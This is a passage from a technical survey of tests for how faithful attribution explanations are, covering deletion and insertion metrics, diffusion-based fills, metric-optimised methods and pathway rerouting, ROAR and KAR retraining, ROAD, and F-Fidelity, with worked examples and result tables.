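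Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with at least two kinds of removal and a random control, and treating the gap between the results as uncertainty. When two kinds of removal give similar results, such as the 77.3% and 77.5% for Qwen 2.5's attention explanation on e-SNLI, the agreement is stronger evidence than either number alone. It still isn't proof, because both removals leave the model with an unnatural text containing only a fifth of the original tokens.

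### Filling the holes with realistic content

Testers can try to make the altered inputs less strange. For language models that predict the next word, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes generating alternative texts instead of deleting words. For images, Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture over many small steps.

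Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that the attribution ranks highest and puts noise everywhere else. The generator then turns the noise into content that fits, while the kept pixels stay fixed. For a picture $x_t$ partway through the process, the generated pixels move in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term makes the picture more realistic. The second uses the gradient of the classifier under test to push the picture away from the predicted class $y$, so that the generator does not draw new evidence for that class. Because the classifier's gradient is not very informative on a picture that is mostly noise, FUD adds the second term only after about 5% of the steps. The tester then records the classifier's confidence for different amounts of kept content. Better rankings keep the confidence higher, so FUD is closer to an insertion test than a deletion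 test.

Zhu and colleagues measured realism with a detector that distinguishes altered pictures from real ones, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 network, the detector scored 0.90 on pictures from ordinary insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on pictures from FUD. FUD's filled-in pictures are much closer to real ones, though the detector can still partly tell them apart. FUD takes a few seconds of computing per image, whereas setting pixels to zero is almost instant.

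Confidence also fell more steadily as more of the image was removed. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every removal lowers the confidence and near 0 if there is no trend. For integrated gradients, τ rose from 0.22 in the ordinary test to 0.69 with FUD. They take the smoother decline as a sign of reliability, but their second term may produce some of it. That term lowers the score of the predicted class, and it can act on more pixels as more of the image is removed, so confidence might decline steadily even for a poor ranking. They do not score pictures that keep only unimportant pixels, partly because the same term would amplify adversarial effects in those pictures.

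Without such a term, a generator can spoil the test in the opposite way. Suppose the tester deletes a dog's face and the generator paints a new one based on the rest of the body. The score hardly changes, so the face looks unimportant even though the classifier relied on it. Zhu and colleagues warn that earlier generative methods may add evidence for the class in this way. The result might show that the rest of the picture already implied everything in the face, but it doesn't show which pixels the classifier used.

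Borrowed words can cause the same problem. Basu and Chakraborty checked 490 texts after filtering and found that 3.7% still contained words that could reveal the answer. Win rates for those texts differed from the rest by 3 points, which could be due to chance. Basu and Chakraborty also concede that borrowed words may preserve some of the task signal, which could make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

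Replacing deleted features with realistic values may also be the wrong comparison for attributions that are relative to a chosen reference input, such as integrated gradients. For example, a model might add two inputs, A = 5 and B = 3. Relative to a reference of zero, A contributes 5 and B contributes 3, so A ranks first. If realistic values are 4 for A and 0 for B, replacing A lowers the output by 1 and replacing B lowers it by 3, so B ranks first. A tester using realistic values would mark down the first ranking even though it is correct relative to zero. Using zero in both the attribution and the test removes the mismatch but brings back unrealistic inputs.

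Retraining the model without the deleted features is another remedy for distribution shift, but the tester then measures a different model. Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave the model unchanged when auditing a system as people use it.

### Rankings trained on the score

Once a test produces a single number, developers can build an explanation method to optimise it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this openly in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, arguing that if the areas under the insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness well, optimising them directly is a principled way to make attributions.

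The insertion AUC of an attribution $a$ over $d$ pixels is essentially an average:

$$\text{insertion AUC}(a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s\left(\text{top}_k(a)\right)$$

Here $s(\text{top}_k(a))$ is the model's score when only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels are visible. Computing every term would take too long, but picking $k$ at random gives the right answer on average. However, a tiny change to the attribution usually leaves the top $k$ pixels the same, so there is no gradient to train on. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the attribution before choosing the pixels. This is equivalent to drawing pixels at random, with higher attributions making a pixel more likely to be chosen. To calculate the gradient, they replace the sharp cut-off between chosen and unchosen pixels with a smooth one.

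With this objective they trained a second network, Ra-NEM, which takes the original model's internal activations as input and outputs a map, leaving the original model unchanged. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It had the best score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took nearly 13.

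The researchers also checked whether the choice of replacement affected the result. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, these were the scores:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM scores best with every replacement, but it was trained on the same three kinds. A replacement it wasn't trained on would be a harder test. Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, which is the result needed to pass the 2018 sanity checks. This test is easy for Ra-NEM to pass because randomising the weights scrambles the activations it takes as input.

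Even a perfect optimiser cannot always find a ranking that gives the best set of pixels at every size. Suppose A is the best single pixel to show but B and C are the best pair. A ranking that starts with A must include A in its pair, so no ranking can be right for both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best AUC gives the best set at every size if each best set contains the smaller best sets, a condition that they admit is unrealistic for many models. They reply, correctly, that any single heat map has the same problem.

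Optimising a method for the score is fine if the score measures the right thing. But when a method has been trained on a test, a high score on it mainly shows that the training worked. Møller and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the reader, as their title suggests.

### The same output by a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show what can go wrong. They built a method called Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which searches for the best mask for each image separately. To keep about $k$ pixels of an image $x$, it looks for a mask $\alpha$ that minimises

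$$-f\left(\alpha \odot x + (1 - \alpha) \odot R\right) + \beta\left|\sum_{p}\alpha_p - k\right|$$

where $f$ is the model's raw score for the class, $R$ is the replacement picture and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping too many or too few pixels. Mask values run from 0 to 1, so a pixel can be partly visible. EQO finds masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, each inside the next, and averages them into a map.

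On ResNet50 and 3,000 ImageNet images, EQO had by far the highest insertion AUC, at 0.849 compared with Grad-CAM's 0.563. But its maps consisted of scattered fragments, and its deletion AUC of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison (Grad-CAM had 0.139). An evaluation based only on insertion would have ranked EQO as the most faithful method.

Zhang and McMillan then ran EQO on a completely black picture, targeting each of ImageNet's other 999 categories in turn. EQO could only blend the black with the flat replacement colour, but ResNet50 still predicted the target category 97% of the time, and the rate was above 92% for every network they tried. The picture contained no evidence for any category, so the pattern in the mask must have produced the prediction.

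They call the underlying problem pathway rerouting, meaning that the altered image reaches the original output through internal features that the model did not rely on for the original image. To detect it, they look at the network's channels, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern. The test has three steps:

1. On the original image, switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most. Repeat until the probability has fallen by half.
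2. Keep those channels off and run the insertion test again.
3. Divide the new insertion AUC by the old one.

The result, $\rho$, is the share of the insertion score that remains after the channels that supported the original prediction are switched off. It was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50 for EQO, and between 0.36 and 0.46 for the other methods in the main comparison. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99% of the score for every method tested on VGG16, so the drop depends on which channels are switched off. By construction, the original image keeps at most half of its probability. The other methods' scores fall by slightly more than that probability does, so they show no obvious sign of rerouting.

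The researchers also compared the channels' activations on altered and original images. The mean squared difference on VGG16 was 3.6 for EQO and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But integrated gradients strayed further than EQO when measured by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activations regardless of their size. Its similarity to the original was 0.26, against 0.34 for EQO. Integrated gradients also had a very low insertion score, so it did not reach the original output.

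The proposed repair, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, the insertion AUC on ResNet50 falls from 0.849 to 0.590, still a little above Grad-CAM, and $\rho$ falls to 0.42. The black picture then produces the requested category only 0.1% of the time. Most of EQO's lead over ordinary methods therefore depended on activations that ClipGrad prevents.

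The diagnosis works less well on transformers. On DeiT-Small, the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, and EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than those of two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). The black-picture test still exposed EQO, with a rate of 99.5%. The ratio also shares a weakness with the deletion test, since switching channels off can put the network in an internal state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and say that $\rho$ can be used to rank methods but not to certify one as faithful.

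Some methods trained on the insertion score may not reroute. Ra-NEM has less freedom to do so than EQO, because it has to apply what it learned from other images and its training masks show or hide each pixel completely. Møller and colleagues did not test Ra-NEM for rerouting. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated rerouting only with zero, blurred and solid-colour replacements, and they think realistic fills may limit it.

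## What does retraining after removal show?

A tester can avoid distribution shift by training a new classifier on images with parts already removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) based the ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) benchmark on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

### The ROAR procedure

1. Train a model on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image, and rank the pixels within each image.
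3. In each image, replace the top $t$% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are five trained models, and average their accuracies, because training is partly random.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of $t$. Hooker and colleagues used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

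A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. ROAR measures accuracy over a whole test set, so it scores an attribution method and cannot show whether any single map is faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) left ROAR out of its comparison partly for this reason.

Retraining also lets the model learn that the replacement value is uninformative. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fixed colour is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way, which a model trained on unmodified photographs has had no chance to do.

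They compare each method with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector). An attribution method has access to the trained weights, so it should beat both.

### A small dataset with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four are informative. Each example $x$ and its label $y$ come from

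$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ and the 16 entries of $\epsilon$ are drawn at random for each example, while the vectors $a$ and $d$ stay fixed. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain information about $z$, which determines the label. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features and is roughly ten times as strong as the signal.

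The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares, then removed features according to the correct ranking, a random ranking, and the correct ranking reversed, which is the worst possible. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst ranking, so a deletion test would have made that ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy under that ranking held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone and the researchers began removing informative ones.

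A two-feature version shows why removing features that are independent of the label makes the model less accurate. Let $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. A model that computes $10(x_1 - x_2)$ recovers $z$ exactly. If a tester sets $x_2$ to its mean of 0, the same model can no longer subtract the noise. It computes $z + 10\eta$ and predicts the label correctly only about 53% of the time. Retraining could not help here, because $x_1$ alone is mostly noise. But in the 16-feature data, the four informative features contain signal and noise in different proportions, so a retrained model can cancel most of the noise using just those four.

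Hooker and colleagues count the quick fall in accuracy without retraining as a mistake by the deletion test. That is right if a ranking is meant to identify the features that contain information about the label. It is less clear if the ranking is meant to identify the features the trained model depended on, which is what faithfulness means. The original model did depend on the 12 noise features, and its accuracy fell because it lost them. The artificial test shows that ROAR can find where the information in a dataset lies, which is not quite the same as finding what a model depended on.

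Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is not the one the method explained. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they say that either the removed inputs were not useful to the model or other inputs contain the same information. They test several removal levels partly because a sudden drop can show the level at which the last copy of some information was removed.

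### The large experiment of 2018

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two smaller photo collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). It tested 18 estimators, which were three basic attribution methods and variants that square or average their scores.

The random control provides the clearest argument for retraining. The network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with it, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost. A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to classify most of these photographs, and removing the top pixels in a ranking will lower accuracy much only if the ranking is good at identifying informative pixels.

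These are the accuracies after retraining with the top 90% of pixels removed (lower is better):

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
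| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than the edge filter. They also did worse than random, except that guided backpropagation narrowly beat random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they say that the basic methods did worse than random at every removal level. In the deletion test without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work because accuracy fell steeply whatever was removed.

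A ranking that contained no information about the images would perform as well as a random one. The basic methods did consistently worse than random, by up to 22 points on Birdsnap, so their rankings must contain some information, but they place useful pixels near the bottom, where they escape removal. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern on three smaller datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network retrained without the top 90% of pixels reached 97.02% accuracy when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients and 78.62% when they were ranked at random. Cai and colleagues attribute this to features with large negative scores, which remain in the image because pixels are removed from the highest score to the lowest.

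### Why squaring and averaging helped

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all start by adding random noise to the image several times (15 in this experiment) and computing an attribution for each noisy copy. They differ in how they combine the scores $g_1, \ldots, g_J$ that a pixel receives:

$$\text{SmoothGrad} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j g_j, \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j g_j^2$$

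VarGrad takes the variance of the scores, which equals the SmoothGrad-Squared value minus the square of the SmoothGrad value.

Suppose one pixel scores 3, −3, 2 and −2 across four noisy copies of an image, while another scores 1 each time. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1, so it ranks the second higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 6.5 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 6.5 and 0, so both rank the first higher. When a pixel's scores average about zero, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give it nearly the same value. Hooker and colleagues think this happens in many images, which would explain why the two methods performed similarly.

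Plain SmoothGrad did poorly. When it was applied to the gradient on Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked as most important and retraining the model lowered accuracy only from 66.65% to 65.02%. People often prefer SmoothGrad's maps because they look less noisy, but the method takes 15 times as much computing as a single gradient.

To test whether squaring caused the improvement, the researchers squared each basic method's scores without averaging over noisy copies, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the scores' signs. Guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 points at 90% removal, and all three methods became slightly better than random. This gain is small compared with the drop to about 10% accuracy on ImageNet with SmoothGrad-Squared, so most of the improvement requires both squaring and averaging.

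Nobody knew why the combination worked so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Song, Cha and Seo later found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that ROAR favours blurry maps, so part of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the area they remove.

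One result on Birdsnap is also a reason for caution. The best rankings there came from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation, with accuracies of 5.21% and 5.20% after 90% removal. Guided backpropagation is the method whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. They tested the plain version, and the averaged versions may behave differently. Still, a method can probably do well on ROAR by highlighting the bird, which doesn't require much information about the classifier.

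Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, got similar results with eight attribution methods on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs. The gradient and integrated gradients again did badly, while Grad-CAM did well. They suggest that Grad-CAM's smooth map hides an object completely, whereas a grainy map leaves parts of it visible for the retrained model to use. The grainy version of their own method did worse than Grad-CAM, and the smooth version did better.

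### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, KAR (Keep And Retrain). It keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with the mean and trains a new model. In this test, a good ranking gives high accuracy.

Hooker et al. (2019) concluded that KAR (keep and retrain), which keeps the pixels ranked most important and removes the rest, distinguished poorly between attribution methods because their accuracies were close together. On Birdsnap with 10% of the pixels kept, accuracy ranged from 48% to 65% across the methods. Under ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the top-ranked pixels instead, it ranged from 5% to 65% with 10% of the pixels left. Hooker et al. suggest that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding those whose removal most reduces accuracy.

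The two tests become more informative side by side. Keeping the top 10% leaves the highest-ranked tenth of the image, and removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth. These are the Birdsnap accuracies for models trained on each:

| Ranking | Highest-ranked tenth (KAR) | Lowest-ranked tenth (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
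| SmoothGrad (integrated gradients) | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (guided backpropagation) | 47.76 | 5.20 |

Integrated gradients did find useful pixels, since a model trained on its highest-ranked tenth was 25 points more accurate than one trained on a random tenth. It fails ROAR because its lowest-ranked tenth is almost as useful. VarGrad with guided backpropagation is very good at leaving nothing useful among the low-ranked pixels, but less good at choosing a small set of pixels to keep. Integrated gradients is therefore the better choice here for finding out whether the highlighted pixels are informative, and VarGrad for finding out whether the unmarked pixels are unimportant.

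Cai and colleagues dispute that KAR separates methods poorly. They say Hooker and colleagues exaggerated the contrast between KAR and ROAR by comparing methods that keep the signs of their scores with methods that remove them by squaring. They compared three signed methods on the STL10 photo dataset, again keeping 10% of the pixels. Accuracy was 60.42% for the gradient, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 71.99% for integrated gradients, against 60.19% for randomly chosen pixels. Integrated gradients also came first on the other two datasets, though its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was only 0.4 points, within the variation between training runs.

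### Recursive ROAR for text

ROAR computes its rankings once, from the original model. Suppose many negative film reviews contain both "terrible" and "awful", but the original model relies only on "terrible". A faithful explanation ranks "terrible" first and "awful" near the bottom. When a tester removes "terrible" everywhere and retrains, the new model learns to use "awful" and stays accurate, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. A random ranking might score better, because the tester will sometimes remove both words early.

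Hooker and colleagues knew of this problem for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, which uses only one feature. For such models they recommend recomputing the importance scores after each retraining. They thought this was unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiments were too large to make it practical.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) made this repetition part of the test. Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks the highest-scoring tokens, retrains the model, scores the remaining tokens with the retrained model, and repeats. In the film-review example, "awful" should score highest in the second round, and accuracy should fall once it is masked too.

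The test gives a curve of the model's performance against the share of tokens masked. Madsen and colleagues summarise it by the area between this curve and the curve for randomly masked tokens. If $b_i$ is the performance with random masking at the $i$-th masking share $r_i$, $p_i$ is the performance with the explanation's masking, and straight lines join the points, the area is

$$\text{ABC} = \sum_{i \geq 1} (r_i - r_{i-1})\,\frac{(b_{i-1} - p_{i-1}) + (b_i - p_i)}{2}$$

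For example, random masking might give accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 with none, half and all of the tokens masked, while masking by the explanation gives 0.90, 0.65 and 0.50. The curves differ only in the middle, by 0.15, so the area between them is 0.5 × 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.075. A positive area means the explanation did better than random masking, and a negative area means it did worse. The score therefore includes the random control, which the deletion AUC does not.

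Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures, including attention, on eight datasets. They used LSTMs with attention, which read a text one token at a time, and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Which measures were faithful depended on both the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues point out that this contradicts earlier evaluations of image models and of attention. Hooker and colleagues, for instance, had called their results remarkably consistent across datasets. If Madsen and colleagues are right, researchers have to test a text explanation method on their own model, even if it did well on someone else's.

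Re-ranking also makes the result harder to interpret. After the first round, the scores being tested explain retrained models that have never seen the masked words. A good area therefore shows that the method works on a series of related models, but it is weaker evidence that the method explains the original model faithfully.

### What retraining costs

ROAR requires training a new set of models for every method and removal level. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, half of them for KAR, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks, 900 of them on ImageNet.

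Cai and colleagues point out that computing the explanations adds to the computation required. A deletion test needs maps for some of the test images, but retraining also needs them for the whole training set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Hooker and colleagues computed integrated gradients in 25 steps, and the averaged versions repeat that for 15 noisy copies, for a total of 375 gradients per image. Ranking the pixels of the training set once with such a method therefore takes about 480 million gradient computations before any retraining starts. Recursive ROAR computes new explanations in every round and must run the rounds in order, while ordinary ROAR can train for all removal levels at the same time.

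Most later users have therefore worked on a smaller scale. Khakzar and colleagues trained three models for each combination of eight methods and five removal levels, or 120 per dataset, and left out ImageNet because it would have needed too much retraining. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) used a nine-layer network on CIFAR-100, another set of tiny photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses CIFAR-10, where removing half the pixels according to its own method lowers accuracy to about 30%. These results may not carry over to larger images and models.

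Retraining takes much less computation on tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) runs ROAR on records of 45,222 people, labelled by income, and 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. It averages each feature's attributions over the training set into a single ranking, replaces the top 5% to 50% of features with their training means, and retrains from scratch. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, and lower is better. Because every record loses the same features, the test shows which features matter overall. An explanation gets no credit for correctly identifying a feature that affected one customer's result if that feature matters little for everyone else.

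Cai and colleagues propose reducing the computation by adjusting the original model instead of training a new one. They keep the top-ranked pixels, as in KAR, and update only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training data for 10% of the usual number of passes. They report that this is 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the explained model unchanged.

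## When does a retraining test mislead?

After retraining, the tester measures a different model from the one the explanation describes, and the two may solve the same task with different features.

Suppose each example has three binary features. The label always equals $x_1$, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and $x_3$ is an unrelated coin flip. The original model uses only $x_1$ and is always right, so a faithful explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. Deleting $x_1$ lowers this model's accuracy to 50%, which is chance. But a model retrained without $x_1$ learns to use $x_2$ and is still always right. The faithful explanation therefore gets the same ROAR score as one that credits only the coin flip.

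A false explanation can even score better than a true one. Suppose the tester removes two features instead of one. An explanation that splits the credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is false, because the original model never used $x_2$. But removing both features leaves the retrained model with only the coin flip, $x_3$, and accuracy falls to 50%. In the faithful explanation, $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie for second place. If the tester breaks the tie at random for each example, $x_2$ remains in half of them and accuracy falls only to 75%, which is a worse score.

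KAR scores the faithful explanation more fairly, because a model trained on $x_1$ alone is always right. But a model trained on $x_2$ alone is also always right, so KAR cannot detect when an explanation wrongly identifies $x_2$ as important.

ROAR therefore measures a feature's importance in the dataset more than its importance to a particular model, as *GANMEX* (2020) also notes. These are the same only if the model uses all the useful information in the data, and Cai and colleagues point out that machine-learning theory doesn't guarantee this. A model may be undertrained or ignore one of two redundant features, and the retrained model can still use the information that the original missed.

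Hooker and colleagues advise testers to mask, before retraining, any inputs they know the model doesn't use. In the example, masking $x_2$ first would fix the problem, because removing $x_1$ would then reduce the retrained model to chance accuracy. This is practical for a small decision tree, whose inputs are easy to see. But a deep network rarely leaves an input completely unused, and a tester who knew which pixels it barely used would already have much of the explanation.

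### Holes that reveal the label

A retraining test can also mislead when the remaining features don't duplicate the removed ones. Suppose cats always appear on the left of a photograph and dogs on the right, and a good attribution method marks the animal. The tester paints the marked pixels grey and retrains the model. Cat pictures now have a grey hole on the left and dog pictures have one on the right, so the new model can predict the label from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad ROAR score.

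Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use a similar example and call the problem class information leakage. They analyse it with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

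$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the label in the altered images, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels beyond what the mask provides, which is the quantity the tester wants to measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

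With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the label contains one bit of information. If the background is uninformative, the first term is 0, and the second is 1 because the mask reveals the label. A flat grey fill leaves the mask visible in the altered image, so the third term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hid the holes completely, learning the mask would add 1 bit about the label to what the image shows, so the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

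The remedy is therefore to replace the removed pixels in a way that hides which ones were removed. ROAD (RemOve And Debias), the test Rong and colleagues propose, fills each removed pixel by interpolating from the pixels around it and adding a little noise. They concede that the mask can't be hidden perfectly in general, because an image and a mask that both depend on the label must share at least that information.

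Rong and colleagues report that, with this fill, attribution methods rank much more consistently between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first. Retraining also makes little difference to the results, so ROAD omits it and saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD is then a deletion test with a less conspicuous replacement value. It tests the model that the explanation describes, which avoids the problem in the duplicate-feature example, but it relies on that model giving sensible outputs for interpolated images that were not in its training data.

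Leakage also affects KAR, but in the opposite direction. High accuracy counts as good in KAR, so an explanation scores better if the shape of its mask contains information about the label. In the extreme case, a method could mark the top left corner of every picture the model calls a cat and the bottom right corner of every picture it calls a dog. A retrained model could then recover the original model's answers from the positions alone, even if the marked pixels had no effect on those answers.

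### Fine-tuning on random holes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, prevent the leak during training by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on inputs with parts removed at random, so the positions of the missing parts carry no information about the label. They use the same copy to test every explanation method.

The test then looks at the $s$ highest-ranked of the input's $n$ elements and removes a random selection of them. The number removed is

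$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the explanation to remove and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. The cap keeps the test inputs similar to those the copy has already seen. The score is the loss of accuracy.

To check whether a test ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations with a known order of quality, so they took maps from an established method and mixed in noise at six levels, from none to pure noise. A good test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. These are the rank correlations for tests that remove the top elements from images, where, in their convention, −1 means the right order and +1 means exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random selection but does no fine-tuning.

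| Dataset and maps | Deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost perfectly backwards on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possibly to retraining runs that did not converge. F-Fidelity was right or mostly right in all four cases, but R-Fidelity matched it in three, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less of the image. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

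When the tests kept the top elements instead of removing them, all four, including the retrained one, put the image maps in the right order. On two text datasets with an LSTM, plain deletion also recovered the known order, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that already handle missing words well. The design assumes that the clean map is good, because adding noise would not worsen a map that marked nothing the model used.

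F-Fidelity can also estimate how many elements matter most. Suppose an input has 100 elements, of which 20 are equally influential and the rest matter much less, and the explanation ranks those 20 first. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.1, so that the test never removes more than 10 elements. With $s = 10$, it removes 5 influential elements, and with $s = 20$, it removes 10. With $s = 40$, it still removes 10 elements, but on average only 5 of them are influential. The score therefore peaks at $s = 20$, the true size of the explanation.

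Zheng and colleagues prove a general version for inputs whose elements fall into tiers of influence, assuming the explanation ranks elements by their Shapley values. The score rises until $s$ reaches the size of the top tier, and it falls once $s$ passes both that size and $\beta n / \alpha$. If $\beta$ were 0.3 in the example, the second threshold would be 60, and the theorem would not determine where between 20 and 60 the peak lies. A tester who wants to locate the peak exactly has to choose a small enough $\beta$ without knowing the top tier's size in advance.

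### Why negative scores distort ROAR

Cai and colleagues attribute the poor ROAR results of respected methods mainly to pixels with strongly negative scores, which the test does not remove. They support this explanation with two theorems.

The first case involves features that two classes share. Suppose wings appear in 60 of 100 bird pictures, 90 of 100 aeroplane pictures, and no others. A picture with wings then has a 40% chance (60/150) of showing a bird. In an aeroplane picture, the wings are strong evidence for "aeroplane", so they score high and the tester removes them. In a bird picture, the wings still point more towards "aeroplane" than "bird", so they score negative and stay in. After the removal, every picture that still has wings shows a bird. A retrained model will therefore learn to treat wings as perfect evidence for "bird", although they previously counted against it.

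By the theorem, when a feature is useful for one class but more useful for another, removing the highest-ranked features first makes that feature more informative about the first class. The proof assumes that the tester removes the feature from every picture of the second class and from none of the first. Real attributions don't separate the classes this cleanly, but Cai and colleagues show the effect in handwritten digits, where removing the positive pixels from a 7 leaves something like a 1, and removing them from a 9 leaves something like a 4.

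The second theorem explains why negative scores can fall on the object itself, even in a correct map. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose "bird" and "aeroplane" both have a raw score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. A patch of wing adds 1 to "bird" and 2 to "aeroplane". The scores become 3 and 4, and the probability of "bird" falls to

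$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^4} \approx 0.27$$

The patch raises the raw score for "bird" but lowers the probability of "bird", so its correct attribution for the probability is negative. According to the theorem, this happens whenever a feature raises the class's score by less than it raises a suitable average of the other classes' scores. Blue patches in the middle of a bird therefore do not prove that the map is wrong.

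The direct fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues got a small improvement by squaring the scores, which fits this account, but signs cannot explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared.

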